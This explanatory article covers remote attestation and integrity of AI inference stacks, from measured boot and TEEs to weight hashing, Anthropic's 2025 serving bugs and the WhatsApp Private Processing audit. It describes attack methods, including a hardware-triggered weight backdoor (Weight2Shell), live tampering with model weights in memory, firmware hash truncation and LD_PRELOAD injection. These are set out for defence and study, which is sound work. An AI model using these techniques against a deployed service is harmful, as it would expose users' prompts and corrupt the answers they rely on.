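# Runtime attestation of AI inference stacks: why the software on hosts and accelerators is hard to verify

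## What is an inference stack, and how can a machine prove what it runs?

In inference, a computer applies a trained AI model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to a user's prompt and returns a response. For most commercial models, that computer is in a data centre the user will never enter. The inference stack is all the software and firmware the computer uses to produce the response, from the operating system to the code inside the chips. Any part of the stack can change the response, and most parts can read the prompt. In remote attestation, the computer sends a distant party signed evidence of the software it started, and that party checks the evidence before trusting the computer.

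An example in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) shows why a user might want such evidence. The user types, "My shadow is the wrong color. What is this medical condition called?" The reply is a fake medical alert demanding 0.24 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a cure available for one day. The user cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model hallucinated or a thief broke into the service. The user wants assurance that Output = Program(Input), where Program is the AI system that is supposed to be running. The user also wants the medical question kept private. This depends on the same assurance, because an encrypted connection does not keep the question private if the program at the other end forwards every prompt to an insurance company.

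### The path of one prompt

Suppose the service rents its machines from a cloud provider. The prompt first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the user's account and picks a machine with free capacity. In the simplest arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes, the provider decrypts the prompt on arrival and passes it on in readable form.

On the chosen machine, the prompt enters a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares the physical one with others. The virtual machine's operating system, called the guest operating system, receives the data from the network and passes it to the inference engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang. The engine splits the text into tokens, batches the request with those of other users and selects the next token at each step. For the heavy arithmetic, it uses a driver to launch kernels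 on an accelerator, usually a GPU. Kernels are compiled routines that, for example, multiply matrices. (The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, but here it is always the "operating-system kernel".) The chip vendor's firmware on the accelerator starts the chip and manages its memory. The tokens of the answer travel back the same way.

Two more layers, the host firmware and the hypervisor, lie beneath this path. The firmware is the first code to run when the machine powers on, and it starts the hypervisor, which creates the virtual machines and divides the memory among them. Neither layer needs to read the prompt, but both can, because on an ordinary machine each layer fully controls the layers above it. The infrastructure provider, who runs the hypervisor, "can read anything in host memory", according to *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's documentation of its own hosted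 service.

| Layer | Its job | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Admits and routes requests | Copy prompts, or send them to a cheaper model |
| Host firmware | Starts the machine | Start an altered hypervisor |
| Hypervisor | Creates and separates virtual machines | Read or change a guest's memory |
| Guest operating system | Runs programs, handles files and network | Swap the engine's files as it loads them |
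| Driver | Connects programs to the accelerator | Copy data on its way to the chip |
| Inference engine | Loads the model, schedules requests | Add hidden instructions, log conversations |
| Accelerator kernels | Do the arithmetic | Compute less precisely, or differently for chosen inputs |
| Accelerator firmware | Starts and manages the chip | Expose the chip's memory |

Encrypting the disk and the network does not close these openings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the prompt, the weights and the answer must be unencrypted during computation, and that methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for large models.

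### Who might interfere

An outside intruder starts with no rights on the machine. They may get in through a bug in how the inference engine parses requests, or through an account as another customer on the same physical host. At first the intruder can access only what the compromised program can, but for an inference engine that already includes prompts and weights. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how a hostile tenant on a shared host can gain access in stages. The tenant can at first read only its own data, may then read some of its neighbours' data through side channels (leaks through timing or shared caches), and may gain an administrator's powers after escaping its virtual machine.

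The operator, who owns or administers the machine, has those powers from the start, without exploiting a bug. An operator can change a workload before it starts, read its memory while it runs, intercept its network traffic, and open the case to attach probes to the memory bus. The operator may be a dishonest company, a rogue employee, or an honest company under a government's orders. Passwords, access rules and logs do little against the operator, who administers them. The problem is hard because evidence about the stack has to come from something the operator cannot rewrite.

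### Measurement and the extend rule

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short number of fixed length, called the file's digest. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same digest. A measurement is the digest of a piece of code or configuration, recorded before the machine uses it.

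A digest alone proves little, since a dishonest machine can send any number, so a digital signature is also needed. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed it and that the message has not changed since. The signature does not show who can use the private key or what software supplied the message. Checking those things eventually depends on hardware and keys that one must trust without further proof, called the root of trust. On a server, this is typically boot code in read-only memory and a signing key inside a chip.

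Measured boot builds on these parts. A machine starts in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control. It sends the measurement to a protected register, often in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

new register = H(old register || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. *tpm measurements in openbmc*, a blog post by the developer manojkiraneda, explains that the old value goes into the new one rather than simply being overwritten. The register therefore depends on everything recorded since the machine started.

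Take three components: a bootloader A, an operating-system kernel B and an inference engine C. The register starts at R0 = 0.

- Read-only boot code measures A, then starts it: R1 = H(R0 || H(A)).
- The bootloader measures B, then starts it: R2 = H(R1 || H(B)).
- The operating-system kernel measures C, then starts it: R3 = H(R2 || H(C)).

Real digests have 64 or more hexadecimal digits, so this example uses smaller numbers. The digests of A, B and C are 12, 47 and 80, and each extension multiplies the old register value by 10, adds the digest and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, the approved files give 12, then 167 − 97 = 70, then 780 − 776 = 4. Anyone who knows the approved files can repeat the calculation and expect a 4.

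| What the machine started | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C as approved | 12 | 70 | 4 |
| A, altered B (digest 48), C | 12 | 71 | 14 |
| The approved files in the order A, C, B | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| A, B, C as approved, then D, which nothing measures | 12 | 70 | 4 |

Altering B changes the final value even though A and C are untouched. B cannot erase the evidence, because the bootloader recorded B's digest before B ran, and only a restart clears the register. In the toy version, an attacker could still hide the change by following the altered B with a component whose digest is 70 instead of 80, which returns the register to 4. With a real hash function, the attacker would have to find an input that produces a chosen output, and no one knows how to do that in a feasible time. An altered bootloader could record a false digest for B, but the read-only code would already have recorded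 the bootloader's own digest. The read-only code is the only component that no earlier component measures, so it belongs to the root of trust.

The table's last row matters most for an inference stack. D might be a plug-in that the engine loads an hour after start. If no layer measures D, the register still holds the approved value while the machine runs unapproved code, so later checks of the register will not reveal D. ANSSI notes that on current cloud offerings the chain usually stops once the operating system has started, before it reaches the workload, which here is the inference engine.

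Because a register holds a single number, the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. In strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, the log from one ordinary Ubuntu machine has 136 entries that went into registers. The log needs no protection of its own, because a checker replays it through the extend rule and the result won't match the register if someone has altered an entry.

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and does not start it if the signature is missing or wrong. Measured boot starts any code, good or bad, and records it so that a remote party can decide whether to accept it. Because secure boot relies on a list of accepted keys on the machine, an operator who controls the list can get any code accepted without a remote user finding out. A measurement also distinguishes between two versions of a program, whereas secure boot accepts every version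 with a valid signature, including old ones with known vulnerabilities, until someone revokes them.

Measurement and certificate checks combine well. ANSSI describes a chain in which the hardware measures the initial code, which contains a certificate and uses it to check the software that loads next. The first measurement therefore also covers the rule for admitting later software.

### Remote attestation, step by step

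The register is inside the operator's machine, so its contents have to reach someone else in a form that person can believe. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplied the common vocabulary for doing this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It defines roles and messages and leaves the protocols to others.

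The machine that has to prove what it runs is the attester, and the signed statement it produces is evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending a prompt. The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the attester's signing key is in genuine hardware. This endorsement is usually a certificate. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce, such as the 4 in the toy example.

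In a typical exchange:

1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. Protected hardware in the machine signs a message containing the measurements and the nonce. This is the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of old evidence, and compares the measurements with the reference values. Its policy may add conditions, such as a minimum firmware version.
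5. It passes an attestation result to the relying party, which applies a policy of its own and sends the prompt or withholds it.

The relying party can be someone other than the user. For example, a model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, a use that Birkholz and colleagues list among their examples. Whoever the relying party is, some decision must depend on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM specification, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that attestations logged but never read do nothing for security.

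A single company or user can fill several roles. For example, a user's own software may be both verifier and relying party. If the cloud provider runs the verifier and also supplies the reference values, the user must again take the provider's word, so it is worth asking who fills each role in any attested service. The messages can also take different routes. In what the RFC calls the passport model, the machine gets a result from the verifier and shows it to each relying party. In the background-check model, the machine sends raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier.

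A nonce shows that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier's request, but the measurements inside may date from a boot weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state can change the moment after it signs. Such evidence is load-time attestation, which covers what the machine started. Run-time attestation, which covers the state of software as it runs, needs other methods.

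### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot also does not stop the operator from reading memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by using hardware to isolate an area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code that runs there. The consortium requires the protection to be based in hardware because a breach in any layer can undo the security of the layers above it.

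A TEE's protection comes largely from memory encryption. The processor decrypts data as it comes in from the memory chips, computes on it inside the protected area, and encrypts it again on the way out, using a key that no software, including the hypervisor, can read. This shrinks the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The base no longer includes the host firmware and hypervisor, but it still includes the processor, its firmware and whatever runs inside the TEE.

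How much software runs inside the protected environment depends on the design. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, which keeps the trusted code small but forces developers to restructure their software. ANSSI also lists SGX's lack of GPU support among the reasons the industry moved on. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. An inference engine can run in it unchanged, along with its operating system and drivers, but the trusted computing base then includes all of that software and its bugs. The protection must also cover the accelerator, where the prompt and weights are held most of the time. Nvidia's H100 GPU has had a generally available confidential mode since June 2024, and Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 7 percent for inference on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

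Confidential computing requires both a TEE and attestation, because approved software outside a TEE is exposed to the hypervisor, and altered software can send data out of even a perfect TEE. A customer who rents a confidential VM but never checks its evidence cannot rule out either problem. Under the standard in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), that customer is not doing confidential computing.

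Sources differ on how well a TEE should withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. The consortium's 2022 analysis includes basic physical attacks, such as listening on a memory bus, in its scope but excludes invasive ones, such as scraping a chip. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Allen and colleagues explain that the reason is commercial, since server processors adopted a weaker form of memory encryption that scales to terabytes at low cost. The vendors' exclusions are the safer guide to what a buyer gets. ANSSI also judges confidential computing insufficient even against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It still recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence because it makes an intruder's work harder and stops casual snooping by staff. No TEE can stop an operator from switching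 the machine off or protect against a manufacturer that certifies a fake chip.

### Genuine, loaded, well behaved

Attestation can support, at most, the claims that the hardware is genuine and that a certain piece of code was loaded on it. It cannot support the claim that this code behaves well, though product descriptions often conflate all three.

The signature and the manufacturer's endorsement support the claim about hardware. ANSSI notes that they alone show only that a TEE somewhere produced the report, not whether the code of interest runs inside it. Measurements that match their reference values support the claim about loading, but only for what was measured.

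The evidence does not show how the software behaves. An inference engine that writes every prompt to a file, or has a flaw that lets a crafted request take it over, still passes the check every time if the reference value comes from that same engine. The Trusted Computing Group writes that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for source code that all parties can inspect and a way to confirm that the running binary matches it.

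Software that works correctly can still run a model that gives bad answers. If the user with the odd shadow had first checked complete and valid evidence, a swapped program would be an unlikely explanation for the demand for ether, but a hallucination would still be possible.

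## Why is it not enough to check the model's weights?

Publishers of open models often release a digest or signature with the weights so that downloaders can confirm they have the publisher's file. A match establishes model-level integrity, which means that the weights are the approved ones. It does not establish stack-level integrity, which means that everything that runs the weights is also approved and unmodified. An operator can load approved weights into an altered stack, so a user could receive a fake medical alert from a service whose weights have the correct digest.

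### How identical weights give different answers

A language model's weights define a calculation that takes in a list of numbers and returns a score for every token that could come next. Other software determines which numbers go in and what happens to the scores. Before the calculation, a chat template wraps the user's message in markers that show who is speaking, and a tokenizer converts the text into numbers. Afterwards, the inference engine uses the scores to select the next token.

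The choice depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The engine converts the scores z into probabilities p with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and only two opening words have scores high enough to matter, "Call" with 2 and "Rest" with 1. With the same weights and the same scores, the answer starts with "Rest" 27 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 12 percent at 0.5, and 38 percent at 2.

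Numeric precision also affects a model's output, and operators have a financial reason to use lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it needs fewer chips when its weights are rounded to 4 bits. Rounding shifts the token scores slightly, and when two tokens have close scores, this can change which one scores higher.

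| Part of the stack | How it can change the response | Does the hash of the weight file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Gives the model different numbers for the same text | Only if the file format stores it with the weights |
| Chat template | Adds text to every conversation, or marks the user's words as the operator's | Only if the file format stores it with the weights |
| Hidden additions to the prompt | Tell the model to favour a product or avoid a subject | No |
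| Adapter (a small set of extra weights) | Changes the model's behaviour on some or all subjects | No, it usually has its own file |
| Numeric precision | Rounds the weights or the intermediate results | Only if the operator stores a rounded copy, not if the engine rounds while loading |
| Kernels and their compiler | Get the arithmetic wrong, for all inputs or only some | No |
| Sampling settings | Make unlikely tokens more or less frequent | No |
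| Cached state (saved calculations from earlier text) | Makes the model continue from a different text than the user sees | No, it exists only while the service runs |
| Filters after generation | Block, cut or rewrite the answer | No |

A publisher can sign every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and the template, but the operator controls most of the rest of the inference stack. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that a deployment may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates as it runs. They add that current checks examine the model files but not the environment that executes them.

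That environment has many weak points. Qin and Gu (2025) report in *MVTEE* that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, has had more than 140 overflow and memory-corruption vulnerabilities since 2019. They also cite an attack that flips a single bit in the inference code or its libraries. The flipped bit can corrupt all later answers while every weight stays correct.

An attacker can also exploit a stack without altering it. The security company CertiK demonstrated Weight2Shell, a backdoor in a model's weights that uses differences in floating-point arithmetic to trigger an AI agent's tool calls only on specific hardware (The Hacker News, *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware*, 2026). Testing those weights on other hardware would not activate the backdoor.

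### What a weight hash covers and what it costs

Users usually check a model's weights by computing their SHA-256 digest on the CPU and comparing it with the publisher's value, which reveals a corrupted download. Checking a signature also reveals a swap by someone who controls the download site but lacks the publisher's key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has written a Model Signing specification for such signatures.

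Hashing time grows in proportion to the size of the file. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say hashing takes several minutes for 100 gigabytes on a CPU and tens of minutes for a model approaching a terabyte. An operator can wait that long once, but hardly every time a server starts. This tempts operators to save the result and reuse it, but the saved result is wrong if the weights change in the meantime.

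For a company with 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each, the paper estimates 50 to 100 hours of hashing. This does not quite fit its figure of several minutes for 100 gigabytes. Hashing 500 terabytes in 50 to 100 hours requires 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, and at that speed 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds, so the timings are best read as orders of magnitude.

The paper, from October 2025, proposes moving the work to the GPU, which can hash many pieces of a model in parallel. The software divides the model into chunks, hashes each one and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. For four chunks with digests h1 to h4, the tree's root is:

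root = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )

Changing any chunk changes the root. If fine-tuning alters only the first chunk, the software recomputes h1, the hash of the pair that contains h1, and the root, then reuses the other hashes. Spoczynski and Melara wrote the hashing code in SYCL, a programming standard that works on GPUs from different makers, and optimised it for Intel's chips.

The paper states that using the GPU cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. It also gives a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can hold only for data already in the GPU's memory. The paper lists the speed of the link between host and GPU as 32 gigabytes per second, so transferring one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds.

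Hashing the weights faster is of limited use if the engine then computes with a different copy. The paper aims to prevent this, but its sample code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, does not. The loader reads the file from disk and hashes it, then calls a PyTorch function that reads the file again, with no check that the two copies match. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads can get altered weights past the check. As printed, the code also labels every file as verified unless the caller supplies the signers' keys.

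Models too large for the GPU's memory have a further problem. The paper's algorithm loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory before loading the next, so the engine has to load the weights again afterwards. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities. Both depend on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends confidential VMs to accelerators.

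Encrypting the weights ties them more strongly to a machine that has been checked. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, a confidential VM receives the decryption key only after its CPU and GPU have both passed attestation. NVIDIA adds that this check typically happens once, at startup. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens to the weights or the engine in the following weeks.

### Three serving faults without an attacker

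In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to bugs in the serving infrastructure alone, with no attacker involved. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of accelerator (AWS Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them.

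From 5 August, one routing bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. The bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more short prompts to those servers. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users got much worse service than others because routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

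Another bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the problem for three days, and Sonnet 4 had it until 2 September.

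The remaining bug arose because Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's compiler moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 1/16, so token scores of 10.01 and 10.02 both round to 10. A 16-bit step that breaks ties by position may then pick the first token, while a 32-bit step picks the second. In Anthropic's code, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out of consideration. The company found the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

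In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause of an earlier bug and removed the workaround for it. The workaround had been hiding a separate compiler bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. With the workaround gone, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, though the same test code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, thought it likely affected Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. It reverted the change on all three models and switched to an exact method.

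By 12 September the company had deployed mitigations for all three bugs, according to its incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

Customers who chose the same model got different quality depending on where they bought it, because the serving stacks differed. Up to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but the share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. The TPU configuration fault and the compiler bug did not affect those two services. A hash of the stored weights would have matched throughout, since none of the bugs altered them.

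Stack-level attestation would not have blocked these faults either, because Anthropic had approved the software and settings, but it could have helped date them. Anthropic writes that it lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. If the attestation evidence had covered the sampling code and the server configuration, a customer could have seen that both changed in the last week of August.

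### Changing the weights after the check

Weights can also change after they pass a correct check. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, in partnership with NVIDIA, demonstrated this in the report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. Once weights, adapters and system prompts are in host or GPU memory, a component with enough privileges can alter them. The report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the state that produces the answers.

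*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two tests in which Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights. In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and users see no sign of it. The researchers used an NVIDIA platform but said the method also applies to other hardware.

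*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own announcement, describes the compromise as outside the visibility of traditional security controls. This is plausible for two common kinds of control. Hashing the weight file checks only the copy on disk, which has not changed. Security software that runs on the operating system depends on that system, and on the firmware below it, for an accurate view of memory.

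An attacker can tamper with a running model in several ways. Firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices all help control the model's state, according to the report as summarised in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). The easiest target is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers. The resulting answers could be less conspicuous than those in the tests. Eclypsium warns that tampering could, for example, lead a coding model to weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe library.

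Some of the evidence on whether attackers can realistically get such privileges comes from NVIDIA. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators update firmware and reconfigure the machine even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and built nine working exploits. Controlling this processor does not by itself give an intruder access to a GPU's memory, but it can provide a lasting, well-hidden position from which to attack the host.

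何 reports that NVIDIA responded to the demonstration by saying that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. These protections are a good defense against an attacker in the hypervisor or host firmware if the service runs in a confidential VM whose protection extends to the GPU. They are a weaker defense against an attacker who takes over the guest operating system or the GPU driver, since both run inside the confidential VM.

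Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, AI servers and management controllers. Ten months before the demonstration, it also announced its acceptance into NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and the company briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Readers need little trust in Eclypsium to accept the basic claim, since any software that can write to memory can change the numbers stored there. Eclypsium's interest matters more when judging how likely the attack is in a well-run data centre, because two successful tests cannot establish that.

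### What an evaluation result describes

Safety evaluators send prompts to a running system and score the answers, so the result applies to the model together with the stack that served it, including the system prompt, the precision and any filter. For example, testers might find that a service refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. If a filter after generation accounted for half of those refusals, another operator running the same weights without a filter would refuse only about half of the requests.

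Small faults in the stack are also hard to detect from evaluation scores. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. As a rough example, if a model normally scores 80 percent on a 500-question test, the standard error, or typical size of chance variation in the score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 percentage points. A routing bug that affects 0.8 percent of requests would affect about four of the 500 questions. Even if it spoiled all four answers, the score would fall by only 0.8 points, well within chance variation. The test would need about 10,000 questions for such a drop to equal two standard errors.

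Testing can change the stack. The compiler bug in Anthropic's service came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. An engineer who turned on those tools to investigate was therefore running a slightly different system from the one users had complained about. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

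An evaluation result carries over to a deployment only if its record identifies the tokenizer, template, system prompt, adapters, precision, engine and kernel versions, sampling settings, filters and hardware, as well as the weights. A change in any of them is a reason to repeat at least part of the test. If the operator writes the record, its accuracy depends on the operator's honesty, since a company could give evaluators one stack and its customers another. Attestation could replace parts of the record with signed measurements where the hardware and software on each machine can produce them.

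## How does the host prove its software, and what escapes measurement?

On the host, the inference engine usually runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), and the processor signs evidence about the VM. Intel and AMD produce this evidence differently, but in both designs the hardware directly attests only to what the VM contains when it starts. Software loaded later, including the inference engine, appears in the evidence only if earlier software recorded or checked it.

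### Intel TDX

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. The hypervisor creates the domain with the help of the TDX module, Intel code that runs in a protected mode of the processor. During creation, the module hashes the domain's first memory pages into a 48-byte register called MRTD. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that these pages contain the virtual firmware, the first code to run in the VM. MRTD stays fixed for the life of the domain.

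Software inside the domain fills four more registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], which start at zero and accept only the extend operation. The virtual firmware records its configuration data in RTMR[0]. It uses RTMR[1] for the operating-system kernel, the boot parameters and the initrd, a temporary filesystem that the machine uses until it finds the real one. RTMR[2] and RTMR[3] are free for the operating system and applications. dstack, a system for running containers in trust domains, uses RTMR[3] for the configuration of its agent program, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026). Intel's name for these registers, "runtime measurement registers", is misleading because they provide load-time attestation. Software can extend them at any time, but they hold only digests of what it loaded.

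To get evidence, software in the domain requests a report from the TDX module and can include 64 bytes of its own data, such as a nonce. The report carries a check code that only the same machine can verify. A small Intel program in an SGX enclave on the host verifies the code and signs the report, producing a quote. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, a key that belongs to the machine certifies the enclave's signing key, and an Intel certificate authority certifies the machine's key.

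The quote contains MRTD, the four RTMRs and 64 bytes supplied by the caller. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also lists fields for the owner's identity and configuration.

### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's SEV-SNP has a single measurement, the launch digest. A separate security processor on the chip computes this digest before the virtual machine runs, by hashing the memory pages of the virtual machine's initial image and metadata about those pages. SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's four extendable registers, so the launch digest has to cover later software indirectly.

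Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) shows how this works in a large service. Private Processing runs AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, on AMD servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Its launch digest covers the virtual firmware and the expected hashes of the operating-system kernel, its command line and the initrd. The firmware then checks the actual files against these hashes.

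The security processor signs its report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives this key from a secret fused into the chip and the chip's firmware version numbers, so a firmware update produces a new key. AMD's root key, which is built into the WhatsApp app, signs the certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate for the VCEK.

### From firmware to inference engine

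| Link in the chain | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP, as Meta uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | The TDX module measures it into MRTD | The security processor measures it into the launch digest |
| Operating-system kernel, command line, initrd | The virtual firmware measures them into RTMR[1] | The virtual firmware compares them with hashes that the launch digest covers |
| Root filesystem | Measured guest software checks it against a known hash | The initrd checks it against a hash stored in the initrd |
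| Container with the inference engine | Guest software measures it and can extend a register | A package loader and an attestation agent check it and add it to the evidence |

The hardware by itself measures only the first row. Each later row depends on the software in the rows above it, so a fault in one row undermines every row below it.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full audit report on Meta's service by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how an insider could exploit this. During a legitimate update, the insider slips a small change into the virtual firmware so that the firmware compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash. Meta approves the new launch digest without noticing the change. The insider then needs a malicious initrd whose hash starts with the right 4 bytes. Finding one takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts,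 or a little over an hour at a million attempts per second. The virtual machine then runs the insider's code while the hardware still reports the approved digest.

The container's measurement, the last in the chain, is the least secure. Before Meta moved its applications into containers, Hess and colleagues warned that an attacker who broke out of one could make the attestation agent report false container measurements. On SEV-SNP, guest software supplies the container's measurement as data for each new report, so an attacker who controls that software can supply a false one. An Intel register would at least preserve what the guest had recorded before the attacker took control.

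### Files that the machine reads later

A running system opens thousands of files. Hashing each one into a register would be slow, and the result would change whenever the order did. A read-only filesystem with a Merkle tree, the structure Spoczynski and Melara use for model weights, avoids both problems. dstack uses Linux's dm-verity to protect its operating-system image in this way.

dm-verity usually works with blocks of 4,096 bytes, each of which has room for 128 hashes of 32 bytes. An image of 4 gigabytes has about a million blocks and needs three levels of hash blocks, because 128³ is about two million. When a program reads a block, the operating-system kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to the root, which takes at most four comparisons. If the block does not match, the read fails.

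The builder puts the image's root hash in the command line or the initrd, so the boot measurement covers it. This hash covers every file in the image, including a library that the inference engine first opens weeks after boot, but not anything the machine reads from elsewhere.

Some inputs have to come from outside the image that thousands of servers share, either because they differ from server to server, like a machine's network address and its chip's certificate, or because they change too often. Meta, for example, publishes a new list of revoked software every three hours, and keeps a channel from the host open while the virtual machine runs to deliver such files.

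Files downloaded after startup can also escape measurement. Meta's virtual machines load model weights and prompts after starting and check each file against a proof that an outside log has recorded its digest. During the audit, Hess and colleagues altered one of these files. The checking program correctly failed with an error, but the main service started anyway because nobody had made its start depend on the check. Meta added the dependency, and a test confirmed that the service no longer starts when the check fails.

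People can also gain access to a confidential VM after it has been measured. Many operators manage containers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line in a running container. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives an administrator root access inside the confidential VM, even though its boot measurements remain valid. The paper's system adds a module to the guest's operating-system kernel that measures the AI application, and a separate service releases decryption keys only to an application that passes. This protection lasts only as long as the administrator cannot tamper with that kernel.

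### The WhatsApp audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta's servers cannot read them, but a model has to read messages to summarise them. Meta therefore needed a service whose data its own engineers could not see. Before launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to test whether insiders could access the messages. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and deployed machines.

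Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and draws four lessons.

**Environment variables.** Meta's virtual machines copied about a dozen kinds of file from an unmeasured disk that the host supplied. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to programs as they start. The variable LD_PRELOAD tells Linux to load a chosen library into a program before the program's own libraries. An insider could save a malicious library as evil.json in a folder on the disk from which the machine copied every .json file, then set LD_PRELOAD to load it. The insider's code would run with full privileges, and the WhatsApp app would still receive valid evidence because the launch digest had not changed.

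Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. The file remains unmeasured, but the guest now treats it as untrusted input.

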